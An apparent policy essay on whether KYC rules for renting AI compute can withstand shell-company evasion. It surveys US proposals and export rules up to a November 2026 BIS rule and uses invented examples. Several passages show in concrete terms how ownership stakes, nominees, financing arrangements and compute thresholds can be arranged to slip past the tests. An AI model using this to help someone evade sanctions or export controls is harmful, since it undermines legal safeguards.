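# Can know-your-customer rules for cloud compute resist shell-company evasion?

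## What a cloud provider has to find out about its customer

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to identify its customers, verify their identities and assess the risk they pose, both before and while serving them. Banks have worked under such rules for decades as part of anti-money-laundering (AML) law, which also requires them to monitor transactions and report suspicious ones. In the United States, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, runs this system. Since 2021, governments have proposed, and in part adopted, similar rules for companies that rent out compute, the computing power on which artificial intelligence depends.

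Compute here means mostly specialised chips that customers rent by the hour. Renting them out is part of a wider business, infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which customers rent processors, storage and networks that the provider keeps in its own data centres. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) puts the IaaS market at roughly $180 billion, with Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google Cloud together holding about two-thirds. Many of the leading AI developers train and host their models on these providers' hardware.

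Governments want KYC in this market to keep barred parties away from the chips and to alert them to large training runs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and widened the restriction a year later. Those controls applied to sales, so a Chinese company could still rent the same chips through the cloud. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, and its size is measured in total operations. A government that learns of an exceptionally large run can ask about testing and security before the model is finished. Allison and Triolo also point to hackers who rent ordinary servers for their attacks. The US effort began with this concern, and for the provider these hackers are another kind of barred party.

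### The steps of a check

Know-your-customer rules come from banking, where the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standard in its Recommendations (FATF, 2012, last revised June 2026). *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) works out what a cloud company would have to do under the banking model. The proposal had no legal force, but it gives a good idea of the work involved.

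The provider first collects the customer's name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered office, directors and tax number, and checks these details, mainly against government registers. It then looks for the beneficial owner (the person who ultimately owns or controls the company, regardless of whose name is on the papers) and records that person's date and place of birth, nationality, home address and identity number. Next it rates the risk. Egan and Heim suggest several warning signs, including strong links to a country of concern, funding of unclear origin, and an order for much more compute than current leading models require. Finally, the provider monitors the customer's usage, and has reason to repeat the earlier steps if a customer that said it would run a finished model seems to be training one.

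Egan and Heim expected the identity steps to be fairly easy, because any company with a bank account has already had to give its bank the same papers. This is true, but it also means that the cloud provider will miss whatever the bank failed to find out. *The Puppet Masters* (van der Does de Willebois, Halter and colleagues, 2011), a study for the World Bank and its Stolen Asset Recovery Initiative (StAR), reported that only three of 31 FATF members under evaluation had been rated at least "largely compliant" on the recommendation that covers customer checks. It also warned against relying on company registers, which in most countries store what companies file and rarely check it. A provider that compares a customer's statement with the register may therefore only be comparing it with what the customer told the register. Standards have tightened since 2011, but one compliance officer's remark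 to the researchers that "any due diligence system can be beaten" still applies.

### Who signs, who controls and who uses

Finding the beneficial owner is hard, and a provider that succeeds may still not have found everyone who matters. In an invented example, Alder Analytics asks a provider for several thousand chips for three months. Birch Holdings owns all the shares in Alder, and Cedar Group owns all those in Birch, which makes Cedar the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain.

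Alder signs the contract. The company register lists it, its director's passport is genuine, and neither name appears on any government list. A provider that stops here has correctly identified and verified its customer but learned very little, because someone may have set Alder up last month to place this order.

Control lies two companies higher. Cedar's shares are in the name of a retired accountant, who votes them as a businessman tells her to. The businessman is the beneficial owner, although no register connects him with any of the three companies. Van der Does de Willebois and colleagues argue that beneficial ownership should be understood this way, as control that can run through shares, a contract or an informal understanding. They caution that checking only for shareholders above a certain percentage is a useful minimum in low-risk cases but will not catch someone determined to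 hide in a high-risk one.

Engineers at a research institute that is barred from buying such chips use them through accounts that Alder opened for them. The institute holds no shares in Alder, Birch or Cedar, so a complete and truthful ownership chart would not include it. This could happen without a conspiracy if Alder were a reseller, a business that buys compute from a provider and rents it to its customers, and the institute were one customer among many. Egan and Heim cover this possibility with a single item on their list, an inquiry "where relevant" into anyone to whom the customer sublets.

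The two aims of compute KYC require identifying different people. To enforce a ban, the provider has to know both who controls Alder and who uses the chips, since either could be the barred party. A government that wants to learn about a training run mainly needs to identify the user, who can explain what the model is for, because the businessman behind Cedar may not know.

Alder is a shell company if it has little or no business of its own and merely holds assets or signs contracts for others. *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018), by FATF and the Egmont Group, defines a shell company as one without independent operations, significant assets, ongoing business activities or employees. (The Egmont Group is a network of financial intelligence units, the government offices that receive banks' reports of suspicious activity.) If Alder instead hosts websites for local shops and buys chips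 for the hidden party on the side, it is a front company, which is harder to spot because its staff, office and accounts are all real. The retired accountant is a nominee, meaning she is listed as the shareholder but acts on someone else's instructions. Some nominees are professionals who sell the service, which is lawful in most countries, and others are spouses, relatives or business associates. FATF added definitions of nominees, and of the "nominator" who instructs them, to its standard only in March 2022. Cedar may be in a secrecy jurisdiction, a place whose laws or practice keep company ownership hidden from foreign authorities, in which case the provider might not even learn the accountant's name.

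### The record from stolen money

The best evidence of how much such devices matter in practice comes from financial investigations, because no comparable body of cases exists yet for compute. *The Puppet Masters*, by van der Does de Willebois and colleagues, examined 213 investigations of large-scale corruption from 80 countries, dating back to 1980. It found 150 cases in which at least one company, trust, foundation or similar vehicle helped to hide the beneficial owner. The team traced 817 such vehicles, including 593 companies, 43 trusts, 40 foundations and 9 partnerships, but could not classify the rest from the records. The 150 cases involved about $56.4 billion, and 112 of them crossed a border. The team also interviewed bankers and investigators, and had researchers pose as customers looking for shell companies and trusts.

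These counts show which tools people use to hide ownership, but not how often they hide it, because the researchers left out cases for which they had no evidence of a concealing vehicle. They also deliberately looked for cases from every region, and acknowledged that the sample was not random. The sample leans towards countries that prosecute and publish in English. The United States is the most common place of incorporation, with 102 vehicles, ahead of the British Virgin Islands with 91 and Panama with 50. The researchers attribute the prominence of American and British cases partly to the documents they could obtain.

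FATF and Egmont Group worked from 106 case studies from 34 jurisdictions, according to FATF's announcement of the study. Shell companies were again the main instrument, while front companies appeared less often. Nominees appeared in a large majority of the cases, and professional intermediaries, such as lawyers, accountants and company-formation agents, in more than half. About half of those intermediaries seem to have known what they were part of. Only four intermediaries noticed something suspicious and reported it. Governments supplied the cases, so all of them are schemes that somebody eventually detected. Front companies may therefore appear less often because they are uncommon or because they are good at avoiding detection.

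The expense of elaborate concealment seems unlikely to stop most people who want to rent chips in secret, since people have evidently found a concealing company worth the trouble when much less money was at stake than a large training run costs. In 82 of the 150 corruption cases, the proceeds were $20 million or less, and in 15 of those they were below $1 million. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of $50 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Fist (2024) argues in *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* that a customer who can afford a frontier training run can also afford shell companies and false identification.

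### Where compute behaves like money and where it does not

Cloud providers need not do as badly as banks and company agents have done, because their position is better in some respects. Thousands of banks can open an account for a shell company, but relatively few sellers can supply a large cluster of advanced chips. The two-thirds share that Allison and Triolo give for the three largest providers dates from April 2024 and covers rented infrastructure of every kind, so it is only a rough guide to AI chips. Other companies, some of them Chinese, hold the remaining third. Still, a regulator can reach much of the supply by dealing with a handful of firms.

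Providers also meter compute, billing by the chip-hour, and Egan and Heim point out that chip-hours convert directly into total operations. US export rules measure a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations it can perform each second multiplied by the length of those operations in bits. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, or nearly 1,000 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. Twenty thousand H100s running for 30 days can therefore perform at most about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and the provider can calculate this from its own invoice without looking at the customer's code or data. Fist remarks that a customer with that many H100s on a fast network is probably not hosting an ordinary website.

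Metering matters more because few intermediaries in the money-laundering cases reported a suspicion. FATF and Egmont Group observe that schemes that look like ordinary business give bankers and lawyers little to be suspicious of, and that countries that also require automatic reports of transactions above a set size found those reports instrumental in spotting irregular activity. Requiring providers to report every training run above a certain number of operations would similarly let a government know that a large computation is under way, although not for whom. Metering also can't reliably show what the computation is for, because running a finished model for many users can take as much computing power as training a new one, and some providers sell services designed to keep them from seeing the customer's data.

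The provider's third advantage is that it keeps the rented chips in its own building and can cut off the customer at any moment. An exporting government cannot recall a chip or control what happens to it once it has left the country.

That power is most useful to a provider that finds out in time, and finding out late is a bigger problem with compute than with money. Both compute and bank transfers are delivered in seconds without passing through customs, but a transfer leaves behind an asset that somebody can later freeze. Van der Does de Willebois and colleagues note that suspicion of corruption often takes years to surface and a trial takes years more, yet investigators may still find a bank account or a house to recover. A training run leaves the customer with a model's weights, a file of numbers that anyone who holds it can copy to another country and that the provider cannot get back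 by closing the account.

A provider may also have too little time to learn about a customer by monitoring it. Van der Does de Willebois and colleagues strongly emphasize continued monitoring because, they argue, the economic reality behind a company becomes harder to hide the longer it deals with a bank. But Alder wants its chips for only three months. Under the rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024, as Fist describes it, a provider would have had up to 180 days to carry out an order to restrict a customer. In that time, Alder's engineers could have finished one training run and most of a second. For large orders, then, the provider has to establish who controls the customer and who will use the chips before it switches them on.

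## The rules proposed and adopted for cloud compute since 2021

No US rule in force requires every large provider to establish both of these things before it switches the chips on. The US government has tried two approaches. The first, borrowed from banking, has providers identify their foreign customers and keep records on them, whatever they want to rent. It led to an executive order and a proposed rule that seems never to have become final. The second, borrowed from export control, requires a company to get a licence before it sends chips to a data centre that will rent them to certain customers, so the company has to find out who those customers are. It led to the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

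### The banking approach

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended. The order addressed foreign hackers who rent American servers to attack American targets, and did not cover AI. It directed the Commerce Department to write regulations requiring US providers to verify the identity of any foreign person who opens or holds an IaaS account. Providers would have to record the customer's name, address, national identification number, means and source of payment, email address, telephone number, and the IP addresses from which the customer logs in.

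The order required a check for any account, however small, so a foreign student renting one small server would have gone through the same check as Alder Analytics with its several thousand chips. The order also let Commerce prohibit or restrict accounts for particular foreign persons or whole jurisdictions, and it identified foreign resellers as a way for hackers to avoid detection. These provisions did not bind providers until Commerce wrote the regulations. The department asked for comments in September 2021 and did not publish a draft until January 2024.

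In October 2023, Egan and Heim proposed a different trigger. Their scheme would apply to customers who use more than a set amount of compute, so Alder would come under scrutiny because of its order and the student would not. They wanted government and industry to revise this "dynamic" threshold as the technology changed, so that it kept covering developers of the most capable models while leaving other developers alone. A fixed threshold would soon cover more and more ordinary customers, because their compute use grows each year. It would also miss some important developers, because better training methods let them build a dangerous model with less compute than before.

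Egan and Heim also proposed dividing the work between the provider and the government. The provider would check identities, keep the records and report high-risk customers. The government would set the threshold, issue guidance on what counts as high risk, hire people able to run and enforce the scheme, and persuade other countries to adopt something similar. This division suits the problem of shell companies fairly well. A provider knows what its own customer ordered and how it paid, but it cannot discover that the same businessman has rented chips from three competitors through three other companies. A government office that receives reports from all four providers has a chance of discovering this.

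### The January 2024 proposal

In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that required Commerce to cover foreign resellers and large training runs as well. On 29 January 2024, Commerce published its draft regulations, which combined this order with the earlier one.

Each US provider would have had to run a written customer identification programme. It would first have determined whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. If they were, its duties would have ended there. If any of them was foreign, the provider would have had to collect much the same details as the 2021 order listed, for both the customer and its beneficial owners, and verify them through documents or other means until it could reasonably believe it knew who they were. The provider would also have had to set out in its programme what it would do if verification failed, such as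 refusing or closing the account. It would have certified the programme to Commerce every year and kept the records for two years after an account closed.

The draft defined a beneficial owner as an individual who holds at least 25 percent of the ownership interests in the customer or who exercises substantial control over it. The retired accountant meets the percentage test because she holds all of Cedar's shares. The businessman who instructs her holds none, but he exercises substantial control over Alder, so Alder would have to name him if it answered honestly. The definition does not help a provider that gets a dishonest answer, and it does not cover the engineers at the barred institute. The login addresses are the only details on the list that point towards whoever is using the chips.

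A hidden foreign party could also have avoided the programme at its first step by ordering through an American company with an American nominee as its owner. The provider would have had to decide whether the customer was foreign before most of its duties to investigate began. That order is awkward because the United States was the most common place of incorporation in the corruption cases that van der Does de Willebois and colleagues collected.

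Foreign resellers were to run their own identification programmes. The US provider had to ensure that they did, give Commerce a reseller's programme on request, and end the relationship with any reseller that would not comply. A separate provision required providers to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce could exempt a provider from the identity requirements if the provider ran an approved programme to detect and deter abuse of its services. The exemption would have rewarded providers for monitoring what customers do. That is sensible against hackers, who leave traces such as attack traffic and complaints from victims, but an unauthorised training run harms nobody while it is under way and generates no complaints.

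The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, and Commerce appears never to have issued a final rule. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the instruction behind the reseller and training-run provisions. He left his own 2021 order in place, so Commerce was still required to write a rule on identifying foreign account holders.

### Why renting did not count as exporting

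Export controls were a second possible way to reach the same customers, but BIS had already interpreted them as not covering remote access. The law firm Wiley reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to the export regulations, and confirmed that view in 2014. BIS understood an export to happen when hardware or code leaves the country. When a customer in Shanghai logs in to a machine in Singapore, the customer receives the results of a computation, but the machine stays in Singapore.

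This reading was reasonable when the typical cloud customer wanted storage or a website. After October 2022, it left Chinese companies free to rent the chips they could no longer buy. When BIS widened the chip controls in October 2023, it asked the public whether and how to deal with cloud customers who develop large AI models.

Egan and Heim had by then argued that controls on renting compute would close the gap and could also be more precise than controls on sales, since a government can limit how much compute each customer gets. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body, opposed another rule (SIIA, 2024). It told BIS that it shared the government's aims but could not see what a new rule would add to those already in place or on the way. It warned that overlapping rules would probably weaken American leadership and make it harder for US firms to do business abroad.

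SIIA's objection about duplication was reasonable at the time, because Commerce published its draft identification rule the same month. It is much weaker now because that draft was never finalized. The commercial objection has held up better. A foreign customer that doesn't want to hand over its owners' home addresses can rent from a provider outside the reach of US law, if one has the chips. The US provider then loses the sale, and the US government loses the information. Fist raises a separate concern about shell companies and false identification, which is that such rules may burden honest customers without catching determined evaders.

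The October 2023 rule introduced one test that the later cloud rule copied. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026), exporters needed a licence from 17 November 2023 to send advanced chips to certain companies even outside China. The requirement covered any company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the BIS list of countries under a US arms embargo. The list has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea. The regulation, § 744.23(a)(3), gave the example of a cloud provider, specifically a data centre company headquartered in China that operates elsewhere.

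Exporters became unsure whether this requirement still applied because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce a newer rule on the same chips. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) confirmed that the requirement still applied. It also allowed genuine data centre operators whose activities were otherwise lawful to keep using and servicing chips they already had, until further notice.

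The test applied to whoever received the hardware. Suppliers needed a licence to supply a Chinese company building a data centre in Malaysia, but nobody needed one if a Malaysian company built the data centre and rented every chip in it to the same Chinese company.

### Two attempts to reach the cloud customer

The newer rule that BIS declined to enforce was the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 at the end of the Biden administration. It got around the old position on renting by adding red flag 28 to BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, which lists warning signs that should make an exporter stop and ask questions. The new red flag applied when a cloud provider was to help train an advanced AI model for a company, if the company or its ultimate parent was headquartered in a country not on an approved list.

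Red flag 28 concerned the model weights a customer would obtain from training, and it left the existing interpretation of "export" unchanged. The same rule had made the weights of the most advanced closed models a controlled item. If a customer sent its weights abroad without a licence after training, the provider might have aided and abetted a violation. Providers therefore had reason to find out who owned a customer before training began.

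The red flag applied only to training, and only to models large enough for their weights to be controlled. It had no effect, because BIS never enforced the rule, announced in May 2025 that it was dropping it, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rescission also removed the control on model weights, on which red flag 28 depended.

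In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, and the bill went to the Senate. It would extend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to remote access, so that BIS could require a licence when a foreign person uses a controlled chip over a network, even when there is no shipment to regulate. The bill would leave it to regulations to specify what a provider must ask or check.

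In the same month, BIS added a KYC requirement to its chip licences for China. To sell certain chips there, an exporter must show, among other conditions, that the final recipient will use "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips (Federal Register, 2026). A company in the country the controls target therefore does the checking, and BIS has limited means of finding out how rigorous that company is.

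### How the November 2026 rule works

BIS filed its current rule on 16 November 2026 and brought it into force three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public had commented, and comments are open until 19 January 2027. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce relied on the 2018 Act to skip the usual consultation. In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule replaces the earlier term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" because an executive order now requires it, but the chips are the same.

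The cloud provision is a new section of the export regulations, § 744.24. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that gives certain customers access to a significant volume of compute. Those customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. The rule covers these data centres wherever they are, although Johnson's report places them in the embargoed countries. BIS will decide on licence applications case by case.

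The rule regulates the chip and makes its future rental a reason to require a licence for the shipment. It still does not treat the rental itself as an export. Wiley concludes that the old position formally remains, but with a much narrower scope.

A volume of compute is "significant" above 12,000,000 TPP in total, or roughly 760 H100s. In 30 days of continuous use, 760 H100s could perform at most about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, and they would need more than two years to match what 20,000 H100s do in a month. The threshold is therefore far below a frontier training run and far above anything a local web business would rent. BIS wanted it to cover running advanced models as well as training them, which helps explain why it is so low.

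The unit, TPP, differs from the one Egan and Heim had in mind and takes no account of how long the customer keeps the chips. This is convenient for an exporter, who knows how many chips are in the shipment but may not know how long anyone will rent them. It also allows a customer to stay just under the threshold indefinitely. A year of continuous use of 700 H100s would yield up to about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

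It is less clear whose chips count towards the total. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s in the same building, none comes near the threshold alone, but together they exceed it. BIS's explanation refers in one place to access for "an entity" and in another to compute for "companies". Morrison Foerster describe a total for a whole data centre, or for several linked ones, and advise operators to consider separating the compute that serves these customers from the rest. They also say industry should comment in particular on the threshold and how compute is added up.

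Whether these rules apply depends on what the exporter or operator knows. The export regulations define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS may infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. An operator therefore cannot protect itself by declining to ask an obvious question. But under the long-standing guidance on red flags, an exporter who sees no warning sign may generally rely on what the customer states and need not investigate further. A bank, by contrast, must verify its customer's identity even when nothing looks wrong.

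The new rule is briefly worded but seems to require more than the old guidance. According to the summary, data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the embargoed countries or Macau. The summary does not specify which documents to collect, what shareholding is too small to matter, which registers to consult or when to repeat the checks. The 2024 proposal covered most of these points. The Treasury directed the new rule, and its bureau FinCEN has written such requirements for banks for decades.

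An operator can still guess the phrase's purpose. If chips in its building turn out to have served a Chinese laboratory, BIS will ask what the operator did to find out who was using them, and sparse records will look like deliberate avoidance. A cautious company with a lot to lose therefore has a strong reason to be thorough, but a company that was set up to supply such a laboratory and can close next year has much less to fear.

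**Headquarters and ultimate parent.** If Alder rents 5,000 H100s, or 79,000,000 TPP, from a data centre in Norway and its ultimate parent, Cedar, has its headquarters in Shanghai, the rule applies no matter how many companies stand between them. It also applies if Cedar is entirely Norwegian but the engineers who use the chips work for an institute headquartered in China, because § 744.24 covers compute that a data centre supplies "to or for" such a company, directly or indirectly. This improves on the 2024 proposal, which covered owners but not users.

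In a third, harder case, all three companies have their headquarters in Europe, but the businessman who controls them lives in Shanghai. A person has no headquarters and is not a parent company, so on a plain reading his control does not trigger the licence requirement. The provider is still supposed to look for him, because its diligence duty covers control by persons in China. If it finds him, it ought to ask who will use the chips. A separate BIS rule covers affiliates of companies that BIS has blacklisted by name. The one-year suspension of that rule was due to expire on 9 November 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025).

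Under § 744.24, an operator that truthfully imported chips for local customers needs its own licence before it takes on a Chinese customer, even a year later. A licence requirement that applied only at export would be easy to get around, because the operator could add such customers afterwards. The rule rests on the export regulations' definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change in an item's use or user even if nobody moves the item. Morrison Foerster explain that the duty falls on whoever has the chips at that point, including someone who took no part in the original purchase. The usual allowance for small amounts of US content does not apply, so the owner cannot argue that the chips are now a minor American component of a foreign-made server.

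This provision comes closest to making cloud companies know their customers. An exporter has to ask about a data centre's plans only once, before shipping, but the operator has to keep asking about its customers, because each new contract or sale of an existing customer to a new parent company could take it over the threshold.

**Existing services.** Data centres that were already supplying more than the threshold to such customers when BIS published the rule have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Under the rule's wording, applying in time is not enough, so operators depend on how quickly BIS decides. Those without a licence will "face future export restrictions". Operators that plan to buy the next generation of chips will take this seriously, but those that already have all the chips they want could perhaps ignore it.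 Morrison Foerster regard BIS's assertions about the legality of such earlier arrangements as contestable. The advice of 2009 and 2014 explains why, since for years BIS's published view was that such rentals needed no licence.

No licence is necessary for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception exempts a large and mostly harmless use of chips, but it depends on what the customer does with them, which providers cannot reliably determine from metering. Several of the Chinese companies that run the biggest recommenders also develop leading AI models. One of them could rent 5,000 chips for its shopping site and use some at night to train a language model.

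### A licence requirement without a customer programme

The rule also added licence requirements for chip shipments to five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, but neither that part nor § 744.24 amounts to a general KYC programme. The rule doesn't require anyone to identify customers below the threshold, report a training run to the government or certify a procedure every year. It doesn't cover hackers, the original concern in 2021, unless they rent hundreds of advanced chips for a company from an embargoed country. The rule serves the first of compute KYC's two aims, keeping barred parties away from the chips, but the government learns of a large training run through it only if someone applies for a licence.

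The requirement also appears to leave out data centres in the United States. It applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and BIS describes its purpose as controlling compute in foreign data centres. Nvidia's sale of a chip to an operator in Virginia is none of these. A Chinese company could rent that chip without anyone needing a licence under § 744.24, and no final rule requires the operator to identify the customer. The 2024 proposal would have covered this customer, and the Remote Access Security Act would let BIS cover such customers.

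| Measure | Trigger | Party checked | Ownership test | Verification required | Reseller duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13984 (2021) | Opening or holding an IaaS account | Foreign customers of US providers | Left to Commerce | Identity check, with details left to Commerce | Left to Commerce | Binds providers only through regulations |
| Egan and Heim (2023) | Compute above a dynamic threshold | Customer and its owners | Beneficial owner | Identity details, mainly against government registers | Ask about sub-customers "where relevant" | Proposal without legal force |
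| § 744.23(a)(3) (2023) | Shipment of advanced chips | Company receiving the chips | Headquarters or ultimate parent in an embargoed country or Macau | Exporter's own inquiries | Does not reach rental customers | In force since 17 November 2023 |
| Commerce proposal (January 2024) | Foreign customer's IaaS account | Customer and its beneficial owners | 25 percent or substantial control | Documents or other means, to a reasonable belief | Foreign resellers run their own programmes | Apparently never final |
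| Red flag 28 (January 2025) | Training a model with controlled weights | Cloud customer | Headquarters or ultimate parent outside approved countries | Inquiry before proceeding | None specific to resellers | Never enforced; rule rescinded November 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Left to BIS | Foreign persons using chips remotely | Left to BIS | Left to BIS | Left to BIS | Passed by the House, January 2026; sent to the Senate |
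| § 744.24 (November 2026) | Knowledge that chips will supply more than 12,000,000 TPP to covered companies | Data centre's direct and indirect customers | Headquarters or ultimate parent in an embargoed country or Macau | "Robust due diligence", with no list of documents in the summary | Indirect supply counts | In force since 19 November 2026 |

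## Ownership tests and how structures pass them

A company that can't rent chips in its own name may try to rent them through another company in which it has a stake, so a rule has to specify how large a stake matters and how to count it. Commerce's 2024 proposal would have required providers to identify any individual who held at least 25 percent of a customer or exercised substantial control over it. The Affiliates Rule, which BIS issued in September 2025 and soon suspended, covers companies in which blacklisted parties together hold at least 50 percent. The licence requirements for advanced chips, including § 744.24, depend on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

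The 25 percent test identifies an owner, whom the provider still has to check against a list or investigate. The 50 percent test determines whether a sale needs a licence, but only if the owner is already on a list. The headquarters test doesn't require a list, so it covers a Chinese laboratory that BIS has never heard of, as well as many Chinese companies that BIS has no specific concerns about.

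### One customer, counted two ways

In another invented example, a barred firm, P, owns 60 percent of company X and 55 percent of company Y. X owns 40 percent of a cloud customer, Y owns 12 percent, and investors with no connection to P own the remaining 48 percent.

The obvious way to calculate P's stake is to multiply the percentages along each chain and add the results. P has 24 percent through X (60 percent of 40 percent) and 6.6 percent through Y (55 percent of 12 percent). The total is 30.6 percent, well short of half.

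The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers US financial sanctions, counts ownership differently. Under its 50 percent rule, which BIS summarised in the Federal Register (2025), a company generally counts as sanctioned if sanctioned parties own at least 50 percent of it, directly or indirectly, individually or in aggregate. P owns more than half of X, so X counts as sanctioned and its whole 40 percent stake in the customer is included. Adding Y's 12 percent brings the total to 52 percent, so the customer counts as sanctioned too. This method reflects voting power, since a majority shareholder in X can normally decide how X casts all of its votes.

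Now suppose P sells 11 percentage points of X and keeps 49 percent. X no longer counts as sanctioned, so its stake in the customer is not counted and only Y's 12 percent remains. P's total under the Treasury method falls from 52 to 12 percent, while its multiplied share of the customer falls only from 30.6 to 26.2 percent. If the buyers are scattered small investors or a cooperative friend, P probably still decides how X votes.

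Multiplication works better for this sale but badly for long chains. If P owns 51 percent of one company, which owns 51 percent of a second, which owns 51 percent of the customer, P can outvote everyone else at each level, yet its multiplied share is only 13.3 percent. The Treasury method gives 51 percent. A rule-maker could require both calculations, with a threshold of 25 percent for the multiplied share and 50 percent for the Treasury total, and flag the customer if it failed either test. That would catch both the chain and the sale that reduced P's holding in X to 49 percent. But P could still pass both tests by reducing that holding a little further, to 45 percent, which would bring its multiplied share down to 24.6 percent.

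The 25 percent test in the 2024 proposal also applied to individuals, so the result depends on how ownership of P is divided. One person who owns all of P has a multiplied share of 30.6 percent at the start. If two people own P equally, each has 15.3 percent, and a provider looking only at percentages would have no reason to name either.

No calculation of ownership will identify P if P holds no shares. P could lend the customer the money to rent the chips and take the trained model in return, while the customer's founders truthfully state that they own the whole company. Something similar has happened in chip manufacturing. The US House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made nearly three million chip components for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm. Sophgo ordered them as its own products and, according to the committee,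 diverted them to Huawei, which had been under US restrictions since 2020 and did not need to own Sophgo to get them.

The table assumes that one person owns all of P.

| P's position | Multiplied share | Treasury total | 25 percent test, multiplied | 50 percent test, Treasury method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of X and 55% of Y | 30.6% | 52% | Caught | Caught |
| 49% of X and 55% of Y | 26.2% | 12% | Caught | Missed |
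| 45% of X and 55% of Y | 24.6% | 12% | Missed | Missed |
| No shares, but lends the money and takes the output | 0% | 0% | Missed | Missed |

### Owners who sold or gave away their shares

Financial sanctions provide a longer record of how owners respond to a 50 percent threshold. OFAC published its rule in 2008 and tightened it in August 2014 by counting sanctioned owners' stakes together. Before then, two sanctioned businessmen could each hold 49 percent of a company without triggering the rule.

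Some owners reduce their stakes openly and with the government's agreement. After the Treasury sanctioned the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska in April 2018, he cut his holding in En+, the energy company that controls the aluminium producer Rusal, from about 70 percent to just under 45 percent. The Treasury lifted its sanctions on the companies in January 2019 under an agreement that also capped his voting rights at 35 percent, required a majority of independent directors, and restricted the votes of some shareholders with family or professional ties to him. Even so, the House of Representatives voted 362 to 53 against lifting the sanctions, largely because members thought he would keep too much influence.

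Others have moved their holdings to relatives. Reuters reported in 2022 that Andrey Melnichenko had ceded the fertiliser producer EuroChem and the coal producer SUEK to his wife the day before the European Union sanctioned him that March. She became the beneficiary of the trust that held the shares. The EU sanctioned her too in June.

Suleiman Kerimov, a Russian senator whom the Treasury sanctioned in 2018, had an interest in a Delaware trust with more than $1 billion in assets. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) blocked the trust in June 2022. Three years later, OFAC fined GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, about $216 million for managing an investment for Kerimov. The firm had dealt with his nephew, and OFAC found that the firm knew the nephew was acting for Kerimov.

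In its guidance, OFAC asks US businesses to check that a supposed sale of shares really took place. It also explains that the 50 percent rule concerns ownership, not control, so a company that a sanctioned person merely controls is not automatically blocked, although OFAC can add it to its sanctions list.

Journalists and several governments were already watching these billionaires' holdings, yet OFAC took four years to block Kerimov's trust. A small company set up to rent chips would attract far less attention.

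### The Affiliates Rule

BIS keeps its own blacklist, the Entity List, of parties it considers involved in activities against US national security or foreign policy, or at significant risk of becoming involved. Until September 2025, a listing covered a branch of the listed company but not a foreign subsidiary that was "legally distinct" from it, even if the listed company owned every share. BIS acknowledged in the Federal Register that a listed company could get around the restrictions by creating new foreign companies, and that it had spent considerable effort publishing rules to list these companies one at a time.

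The Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, replaced this standard with the Treasury's method. In BIS's worked example, one listed company owns 35 percent of Company C and another owns 15 percent. Their combined 50 percent meets the threshold, so C falls under the same restrictions as its owners. If C owns half of Company D, the restrictions also apply to D. If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply.

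The rule also added red flag 29 to BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance. An exporter that knows a foreign customer has a listed owner must find out how much that owner holds. If it can't, it must apply for a licence or find an exception that applies. This is sensible, because the customer gains nothing by hiding the size of the owner's stake. The weakness is that the exporter must first know that there is a listed owner. When it doesn't, BIS relies on strict liability, under which an exporter can be penalised for an unlicensed shipment even if it was unaware of the owner.

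Several structures pass the test. A company that is 49 percent owned by a listed company passes, though BIS treats a significant minority stake or shared directors as a warning sign that calls for more diligence. The restrictions also extend only from a listed company to the companies it owns. If an unlisted parent owns both a listed laboratory and a second company, the second company isn't covered, and BIS only advises caution in dealing with the parent.

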